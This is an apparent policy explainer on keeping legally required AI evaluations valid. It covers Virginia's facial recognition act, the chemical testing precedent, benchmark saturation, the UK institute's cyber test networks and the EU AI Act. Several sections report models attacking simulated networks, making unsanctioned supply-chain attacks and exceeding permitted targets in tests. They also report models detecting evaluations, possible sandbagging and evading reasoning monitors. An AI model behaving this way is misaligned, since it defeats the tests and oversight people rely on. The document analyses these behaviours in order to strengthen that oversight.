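# Keeping legally required AI evaluations valid as AI capabilities grow

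## What a mandated evaluation is, and why toxicity testing is a useful comparison

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. A mandated evaluation is one that the law requires someone to run, usually the company that built the model and sometimes a government body. Such laws are recent and few. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those six require the model's developer to evaluate it: Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act on AI. Nearly all the other provisions are in guidance, strategies or bills that no legislature has passed.

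Any law that requires AI evaluations may stand for decades, while a test of AI can stop being useful within a year. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Stanford University's annual AI Index has warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", meaning that models soon score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Legislators who name a test may lock in an outdated one, but if they name none, the company being tested may end up choosing its own.

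### A test written into statute

Virginia provides a small, fairly complete example of a mandated evaluation, though for a narrower kind of AI than chatbots. In 2022 its legislature allowed police to use facial recognition software only if the software had been through one particular test. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) described Virginia as the first state to impose such a condition. Under the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, which covered campus police, the state's purchasing division could approve a product only if the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had evaluated it in the Face Recognition Vendor Test. The algorithm also had to reach "at least 98 percent true positives" on at least one relevant dataset, with minimal variation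 by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors had to submit new NIST results every year. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* applied identical wording to the State Police.

A true positive here means the software finds the right person when that person is in the database. The best products had exceeded the required 98 percent years before. NIST reported in 2018 that the most accurate algorithms, given good portrait photographs, could search a gallery of 12 million people with error rates below 0.2 percent. In February 2023, the month after local police could begin using the technology, one developer's software correctly matched 99.88 percent of faces in a gallery of that size, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. The legal standard therefore allowed about seventeen times as many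 misses as the leading product made on that dataset.

NIST then renamed the test. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* explains that the agency split the old programme in two, one part for recognising people and one for analysing images of faces. NIST slides on the website of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, date the old name from 1999 to 2023. Virginia's statute kept the old name, and so did the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), which sent police chiefs the list of approved algorithms in June 2025. The directive tightened the requirement somewhat. It kept the statute's figure of 98 percent but asked for it on at least five datasets in one type of NIST test, or on three in another, where the statute had asked for one.

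The arrangement ended on July 1, 2026, when the 2022 act expired under its own terms. The legislature had not amended the name or the number in those four years. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists the act among the laws expiring that year. Campus police then fell under an older rule that requires a department to have express statutory authority before it buys or deploys the technology.

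It can have done little harm. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported using the software in 2023 or 2024, though three of the 154 departments in a follow-up survey said they had. A pass mark that good products clear easily is also not a fault in itself, since manufacturers are supposed to meet a minimum standard. Whether Virginia's was a good minimum depends on what the test measured.

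### The four parts of a testing law

A testing law combines a duty to test, a test method, a threshold and a consequence. The duty sets out who must test what, and when. The method is the written procedure for getting a result from a model and interpreting it. The threshold is the result that triggers the consequence. Virginia's legislators put all four into one paragraph of statute.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, distributes the four parts differently and keeps them unusually distinct. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and in particular their ability to attack computer systems. It is not a mandated evaluation in the strict sense, because developers take part voluntarily and the order bars any reading of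 its testing section that would authorize a compulsory licence.

| Part | Virginia's act, 2022 to 2026 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Vendors need a NIST evaluation before approval and fresh results each year | Federal agencies must develop and maintain a benchmarking process |
| Test method | NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test | A classified process that the agencies design |
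| Threshold | 98 percent true positives, with minimal demographic variation | The level of cyber capability that makes a model a "covered frontier model" |
| Consequence | No approval for police use without a pass | Developers may give the government access up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |

Each part can become outdated at a different rate. In Virginia, the threshold was already behind the technology when the act took effect. The method held up much better because NIST kept running and updating it. The February 2023 results were the twenty-first update of that part of the test. Only the method's name in the statute became outdated. The duty and the consequence continued to work until they expired. Naming a test that a competent agency maintains therefore did less damage than setting a number that nobody was responsible for reviewing.

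The consequence in the executive order changed before a test existed. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that an earlier draft had called for access up to 90 days before release. The agencies can also replace the benchmark or change the threshold without asking the president for a new order. That flexibility creates uncertainty for developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and that the definition seems meant to come from the classified process, which makes it hard for a company to tell whether a model is in scope.

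For frontier models, the test method can be the part of a mandated evaluation that goes out of date fastest. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, builds simulated computer networks for them to attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, was the first model to complete one of these tests, a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The institute reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy. By the start of December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into it in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). If a statute had specified the first network in April, it would have been requiring an easy test by late December.

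Keeping the parts separate also lets countries share a test method even though they disagree about whether testing should be compulsory. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised evaluations could serve both voluntary and mandatory regimes and spare companies the cost of repeating work for each country.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

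A duty to "evaluate" a model leaves open what the evaluation should measure, and there are three main candidates.

- A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when the testers try to get the most out of it.
- A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice.
- A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections around a model stop people from misusing it.

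Zero Energy is a capability evaluation. Its testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are on. The institute also published a propensity result in September 2026, finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) describes a family of safeguard benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests.

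A model can do well on one kind of evaluation and badly on another. A model that refuses every harmful request in a benchmark may still be able to break into a network once somebody gets around the refusals. If a law requires an evaluation without specifying the kind, a company can therefore choose whichever is cheapest or makes its model look best.

### Reliability, relevance and validity

Suppose a swimming pool hires lifeguards by weighing the applicants. Anyone who steps on the scale three times gets the same figure, and a second scale gives that figure too, so the scale is reliable. Reliability is how closely a test's results agree when someone repeats it, in one laboratory or in several. But weight is a poor guide to whether a person can rescue a drowning swimmer, so the scale lacks relevance, which is how well a result tracks what the tester cares about. A test is valid for a stated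 purpose when it is both reliable and relevant for that purpose. The definition has to include the purpose because the same scale is valid for working out the postage on a parcel.

Virginia's test looks reliable, because an algorithm that processes the same photographs twice should score much the same both times. The test's relevance to police work is harder to defend. Investigators often start from a dim or angled image, and the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* warns that outside good photographic conditions accuracy "falls off sharply". In NIST's own 2018 results, at least 10 percent of images showed marked ageing or were of poor quality. For these images, the software often found the right person, but with so little confidence that correct matches looked no different from false ones and a human had to decide.

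The statute also set no limit on false positives, where the software picks out the wrong person. Virginia's list of approved algorithms drew partly on NIST figures that count a search as successful when the right face ranks first, with no minimum similarity required. Software run without such a minimum will return a name even when the person is not in the database.

The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical* concludes that NIST's benchmark testing is insufficient for law enforcement and that agencies should test the whole system, including human examiners, as they actually use it. The ACLU of Missouri similarly objects that a compulsory score can hide deeper problems and make the technology seem safer than it is in practice. Virginia's legislators did ask for datasets "relevant to the application", and the 2025 directive reminded police that results depend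 on trained examiners as well as on the algorithm. But raising the minimum score from 98 to 99.8 percent would have fixed only the outdated threshold, without giving police any more information about how the software performs on grainy footage from a car park.

Testers of frontier models make the same complaint. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, told Axios that current tests cover only the basics of hacking and that the field is far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

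### The chemical precedent

Chemical regulators ran into these problems decades earlier. Governments require data on a substance's hazards, such as whether it irritates the skin or damages genes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, agrees on the methods for producing that data and publishes them as Test Guidelines. Laboratories run the tests under quality rules called Good Laboratory Practice. National or regional regulators then decide whether to allow, restrict or label the substance. According to the OECD, the system dates from a 1981 decision that also lets companies use the same study in different countries instead of repeating it for each one.

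Of the four parts, the OECD maintains the test method, while the governments that legislate remain responsible for the duty, most thresholds and the consequence. A committee can therefore revise a method without any parliament reopening its chemicals law, as long as the law refers to the method in a way that allows for revisions.

Toxicity testing is an apt comparison with AI partly because the law depends on a science that keeps changing. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance*, the main text on how to show that a toxicity test is reliable and relevant, calls its subject "rapidly changing and evolving". It dates from 2005, and toxicologists are now revising it to reflect twenty years' experience, according to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* (2026). The principles in the 2005 document were written for tests based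 on biology, but it allows that they might suit other methods too.

The other is that firms test their own products. A chemical manufacturer produces the safety data, or pays a laboratory for it, and so has an interest in the result. AI companies are in the same position. Self-assessment was the most common form of evaluation in the survey of twenty jurisdictions. An agreed method gives a company less freedom to choose tests that favor its product. The OECD argues for validated methods partly on legal grounds, because their data are less open to dispute and give companies and regulators more certainty.

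The chemical system is still slow and expensive. The OECD estimates that validating one method costs between €200,000 and €500,000 in laboratory expenses, excluding staff, and can take a couple of years or more. After four decades of work, regulators can do without animal tests only for a few hazards, such as skin and eye irritation and skin sensitisation. The system is a useful comparison because it has a long record, which includes its failures.

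Three differences limit how far that record carries over to AI. Developers replace their models within months, whereas benzene is the same molecule it was in 1981. Some AI models can detect that they are being tested, which no chemical can do. The questions in an AI evaluation can also end up in the next model's training data, a problem that toxicity tests don't have.

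## How AI evaluations stop being valid

Toxicologists usually stop relying on a toxicity test because they learn something new about the test or the hazard. An AI evaluation can lose its validity even if its questions and scoring rule don't change, because it is used on newer models or because someone learns how to get better performance from a model that has already been tested. Saturation is the best-measured form of this loss.

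### Saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined how often benchmarks saturate and which ones resist saturation. They did the work for the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluations, and presented it at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released between January 2022 and November 2025. They dropped those that few reports used or that lacked a current leaderboard (a public table of models' scores), then added some widely cited benchmarks and others to fill gaps. The final set contained 60 benchmarks, all text-only.

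Their definition requires the top models' scores to be statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. They call it stagnation when only the first condition holds. For example, the leading models might all be stuck at 20% until a technical breakthrough spreads their scores out again. In their conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a case where that happened.

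The study's saturation index compares the spread of the top scores with the noise in them. The researchers divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error, which is roughly how far the gap would move by chance if testers wrote a new set of questions of the same kind. If the result is R, the index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as R grows. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation and means the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. An index of 0.9 or more counts as very high and means the gap is under a third of a standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

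Take a benchmark of 200 questions on which the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best 95%. The gap is 2 percentage points, or four questions. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 200 + 0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.020,

which is also about 2 points. Statisticians usually want a gap of 1.96 standard errors before they treat a difference as real, and here that would be nearly 4 points. The benchmark therefore cannot rank these two models. It would need about 740 questions for a 2-point gap to pass.

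Both models answered the same questions, which can make a comparison more precise, but this one is still inconclusive. In the case that gives the strongest evidence of a difference, the lower-scoring model misses the six questions that the higher-scoring one missed, plus four more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, all four extra misses would belong to the same model one time in eight.

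This calculation gives the example an index of about 0.35, which the study classes as moderate. The study's default setting gives 0.93, or very high, because it replaces the number of questions with its square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. Two hundred questions then count as about fourteen, which raises the standard error to more than 7 points.

That choice affects the headline figure. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number of questions instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. Counting every question can only lower the index, so the figure of 29 would probably shrink. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, however low it is, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated. There is good evidence that many benchmarks no longer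 separate the top models, but the estimate of "nearly half" is uncertain.

Of the benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This difference is not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats it only as suggestive. However, in a regression that combined all the properties studied, age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Saturation did not depend on whether models chose from a list of answers or wrote their own. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but mostly because they were newer.

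Benchmarks curated by experts held up better than others of a similar age, but one model has since scored at or near the maximum on some of the hardest. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. The study's definition looks at five models, so one model's scores do not meet it, but they leave later models almost no room to improve.

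If every leading model passes a valid benchmark, the models can do the task, so saturation is not a defect in itself. Akhtar and Reuel regard saturation on a benchmark with known flaws as the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled.

### Leaked questions and secret tests

Language models train on huge amounts of web text, and many benchmarks are on the web too. If the training text includes the test questions, or close variants of them, a model can reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected whether models had seen the relevant code in training. Many of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed also had faulty checks, which rejected correct solutions.

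On a capability test, leakage makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but on a safeguard test it can make the model look safer. A model that has trained on the requests in a safeguard test may refuse them all and still comply when somebody rephrases one. Developers have little incentive to look for leaks that make their models look safer.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise benchmark creators not to rely solely on keeping questions secret. They attribute the finding to developers learning what sort of questions a test contains and improving their models on that sort, without seeing the questions themselves.

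However, the comparison covered 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones, too few to establish that secrecy makes no difference. The study also measured saturation, not leakage. A secret test may saturate quickly because models have really improved, and its scores will still be more trustworthy than those of a test whose answers are online. Legislators could reasonably require secret questions for that reason, as long as they did not expect the test to last longer.

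The study offers little direct evidence of how much leakage contributes to saturation. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as leaked data, wrong answers or ambiguous questions. Those forty were more saturated than the rest, but they were also about 20 months older on average, and the researchers could not separate the effect of age from that of the quality problems.

### Ranking models and checking them against a threshold

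Akhtar and Reuel warn that fixed lists of benchmarks used in governance may be especially vulnerable to saturation, because officials often cannot update the lists as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. The harm depends on what the law uses the scores for.

The study defines saturation as a failure to rank models. A customer choosing between two models wants a ranking, but a regulator usually needs to know whether a model is above or below a danger threshold. If two models are both far above it, their order is irrelevant. Suppose the law set a threshold of 80% on the 200-question test. A score of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so both models in the example are clearly above the threshold, even though their scores don't show which is better.

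It is harder to tell whether a score of 80% on that test indicates danger. If the questions are easy, harmless models will reach 80% as well. An easy test can rule out dangerous capabilities in models that fail it, but a pass shows only that a harder test is worth running.

A saturated easy test therefore keeps one legal use, which is to clear weak models. A low score can do this if the dangerous activity requires the skills tested and the testers got the model's best performance. A high score cannot show that a strong model is dangerous, because the test contains nothing hard enough to reveal dangerous ability. *EvalSafetyGap* makes the related point that a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter but is less reliable for ranking models. Passing a very hard test is a serious warning, but a model that fails it may still have considerable dangerous ability below that level.

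Testers can measure a wider range of capability by sorting tasks into tiers of difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports the model's results on several of the company's sets of hacking tasks. The model solved 20 of 22 short, self-contained challenges at least once, so that set can measure little further improvement. In a harder set, FrontierCyber, models must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top tier, "elite".

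The model unexpectedly did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done slightly better on hard challenges (17%) than on easy ones (14%). Chance may explain some of this, but a legal threshold at "hard" would depend on someone's estimate of difficulty, which the models' results do not match very closely.

### The UK's test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute moved from an easy test to a hard one in 2026, and models beat both within eight months. Before it built simulated networks, the institute relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

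Those challenges test single skills, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a corporate network with a 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over its ten attempts, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network still separated the leading models well in April, but the institute predicted that this would not last because the network had no defences.

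OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete AISI's 32-step hacking test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview then doubled the earlier version's success rate and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

| Network | Model | Successful runs |
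|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 |

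Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder than The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Constantin reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote when the results came out on 1 December.

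The institute tracks the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would take. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since outpaced that rate too. Even at the February rate, this length would more than double in the five months it takes engineers to build the test.

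When a test's success rate no longer separates models, the time and money they need to succeed may still do so. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded every time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

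Zero Energy worked better as a threshold test because it could show whether a model can find its own way into a hardened network, which the easier network could not. The institute said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Saturation made the test less useful for comparing models, but it did not weaken that finding.

### Better elicitation after the test

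Elicitation is the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. A low score is evidence that a model can't do a task only if the testers tried hard enough. Months later, someone with more money or a better method can overturn the result without changing the model.

The limit on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, can by itself make a large difference to an evaluation's result. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit, and the institute expected it to improve further with more tokens. The model's three successes in ten attempts are therefore best read as a minimum.

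Time limits can have the same effect. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so testers who stopped every run after one day would have recorded at least half of the successful runs as failures. A regulator who saw only those results could have badly underestimated the model.

Refusals distort capability scores too. Developers train models to refuse some requests that could be either harmless or harmful, and in a capability test a refusal looks like a wrong answer. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI as saying that it counts such refusals as successes in its biological tests to get "a conservative upper bound on performance". The commentary also suggests that the model's few large gains on those tests were probably artefacts of this adjustment. The upper bound is a poor basis for declaring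 a model dangerous, but it is the right figure for clearing one, because if even the upper bound falls below the threshold, refusals cannot be hiding a dangerous ability.

Safeguard results can change even faster, because they hold only for the configuration tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment of several configurations of the same underlying model, which began about three weeks before the model's release. In one early variant, OpenAI had switched off the separate filters for biological content, and the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. With the full production safeguards on, every variant refused every request. A certificate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" that did not specify the configuration would have covered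 both the variant that rarely refused and those that always did.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, October 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often knew when testers were evaluating it, according to Anthropic's own technical report on the model. This awareness makes a result misleading only if the model behaves differently because of it, and the opportunity to do so varies with the type of evaluation.

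In a capability evaluation, testers usually tell the model what to do, as when the AI Security Institute directed Mythos Preview to attack its networks. A model that detected the test could look weaker only by deliberately doing badly. A propensity evaluation is easier to invalidate because testers want to know what the model would do if the situation were real. A model that behaved well whenever it detected a test would pass every time, in every laboratory. The test would look perfectly reliable but have very little relevance to real situations, and repeating it would not expose the problem.

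GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 illustrates how hard these results are to interpret. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. On September 9, six days after publishing the model's technical report, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability" across settings, and tells readers to consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

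The UK institute's September result on unsanctioned supply-chain attacks pointed in the opposite direction. The two propensity tests could have disagreed because of evaluation awareness, training on situations that resembled OpenAI's test, or differences between the tasks. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Evaluators can look for awareness of being tested by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI calls it "verbalized metagaming" when a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. This method detects only what the model writes down. In its November report on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI found more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read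 its reasoning. If that trend continues, a chain of thought that doesn't mention testing will be weaker evidence that a model believed the situation was real.

### The gap between the test and the harm

An evaluation doesn't measure real-world harm directly, so a regulator who relies on one has to assume something about how its tasks relate to that harm. The Last Ones, a cyberattack evaluation, was easier than many real targets because it had no active defenders, few of the usual defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given network access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

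A failed test can also mislead. The original Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a network meant to measure a model's ability to attack industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the sections that simulate ordinary office computing, so its failure was weak evidence that it couldn't attack industrial controls.

Zero Energy more closely resembled a real company's network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists two caveats besides the disabled safeguards: no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

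Switching off the safeguards is the right choice if the legal threshold concerns capability, since a thief who copied the model could remove them. The head start and the missing security team are bigger problems because they made the task easier than a real attack. But the models also worked without human help, whereas a criminal with some expertise could step in whenever a model got stuck. In April the institute said it planned to test models on networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would at least add the missing defenders.

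## How current AI laws specify evaluations

A law that requires an AI evaluation can set the test method itself, or leave it to officials, to a code or technical standard, or to the company that built the model. This determines who can replace a test that stops working and how long that takes. Virginia's facial recognition act set the method in the statute. The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law on testing frontier models, combines the other three approaches.

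### A number in the statute

The AI Act uses a training-compute threshold to determine which frontier models a company must test, but it does not name the tests. *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website explaining the Act, sets out which models carry "systemic risk", the legal status that brings a duty to evaluate. The Act presumes that a model has this status if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train it.

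Training computation is an imperfect proxy for capability, and the relationship between them changes. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation, while cheaper hardware lets more companies pass the threshold with models far behind the frontier. In a 2025 statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code complained about the second problem. They said they had written the code for about 5 to 15 companies. The threshold had covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years.

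Unlike Virginia's 98 percent, the EU's threshold has an official reviewer, the European Commission. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold, and to supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a rule it writes under a power granted by the statute. This is much quicker than amending the statute. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three.

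The European Commission can change the training-computation threshold in Article 51 of the EU AI Act, but the version in force in late July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, still set it at 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A company whose model is above the threshold but unremarkable has to make the case itself that the model should not be classified this way.

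### The European duty to evaluate

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This is a state-of-the-art clause, which legally requires the best current methods without naming them. Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

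Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation protocols to be both standardised and state of the art, which is hard to achieve. A protocol becomes standardised after many people have agreed on it, and by then somebody has usually built a better one. In November 2026, the UK institute's Zero Energy network was about as advanced as any cyber test, but it was a single network built by one institute and its partners. A company could use an agreed protocol that is a little behind or an advanced one that nobody else has adopted, and Article 55 does not specify which is preferable.

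The article gives companies three ways to show compliance. The safest is to follow a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. This gives a company a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators start by assuming it has met the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, a company may rely on a code of practice. A company that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

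No standard for evaluating frontier models appears to be close. In July 2026, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed the European AI standards in preparation. They covered topics such as risk management, cybersecurity, logging, bias and data quality, and none was about evaluating general-purpose models. For now, the code is the only detailed text on how to meet the duty, and it is legally weaker than a standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they give no presumption of conformity.

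### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. The safety chapter commits signatories to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of each systemic risk. It suggests methods such as question sets, benchmarks and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but doesn't require any particular one. Every evaluation programme must, however, include some open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

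The chapter's third appendix requires every evaluation, whichever method a company picks, to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are accurate within the test's own setting. A company can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, and precautions against training on the test questions. External validity means the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get the same results using the same materials. External validity is close to what toxicologists call relevance, and reproducibility is part of what they call reliability.

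The appendix also deals with most of the ways in which a sound test can give a wrong answer:

- Testers must put at least as much skill into eliciting dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model would.
- They must give the model tools like those it will have in use.
- They must try to minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.
- Where appropriate, they must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
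- They must have enough time and computing power for long runs and repeats. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

A company that stopped every run on Zero Energy after a day would struggle to defend its result under these terms. Because the code doesn't name Zero Energy or any other test, its terms can also be used to reject bad evaluations developed after it was written.

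The code's opening recitals allow a company to use a simpler method than the most advanced one if the simpler method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A company can therefore still use a saturated test to rule out systemic risk from a weak model.

A related exemption is more vulnerable to saturation. It lets a signatory skip an otherwise required outside evaluation by treating a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. A much more capable model could therefore qualify if the benchmarks are saturated. To guard against this, the code requires that the benchmarks be at least state of the art and that the signatory have no other reason to think the new model riskier. The signatory itself initially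 judges whether both conditions are met.

A second exception to outside evaluation applies when a company looks for qualified independent evaluators and finds none. A public call open for 20 business days counts as an adequate search. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

The Act requires testing, but companies that sign the code choose much of the method and set their own thresholds. For each risk the code specifies, such as large-scale cyberattacks, a company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it may not release a model whose risks fail its own criteria.

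Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report on its evaluations and its reasons for going ahead. It must also record why it considered a particular method good enough, and provide that record on request.

### How the code changes

The European Commission has promised that the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, which is a long time in this field. The experts who led the drafting had proposed the same schedule, plus emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases.

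The slow revision schedule matters less than it would if the code named specific tests, because what counts as "state of the art" changes without redrafting. The code's specific figures, however, stay the same until someone revises them. If models start to need months of testing, 20 business days will look as dated as Virginia's 98 percent, and companies will be able to cite the code as evidence that it is usually enough.

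A revised code also does not bind the companies that signed the old one. The European Commission will invite signatories to sign each new version, and a company that dislikes a stricter revision can withdraw at any time and offer the Commission an alternative means of compliance. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the research institute GovAI, points out that the code also informs the Commission's view of what non-signatories do, so a company may not gain much by leaving.

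### High-risk rules that waited for their standards

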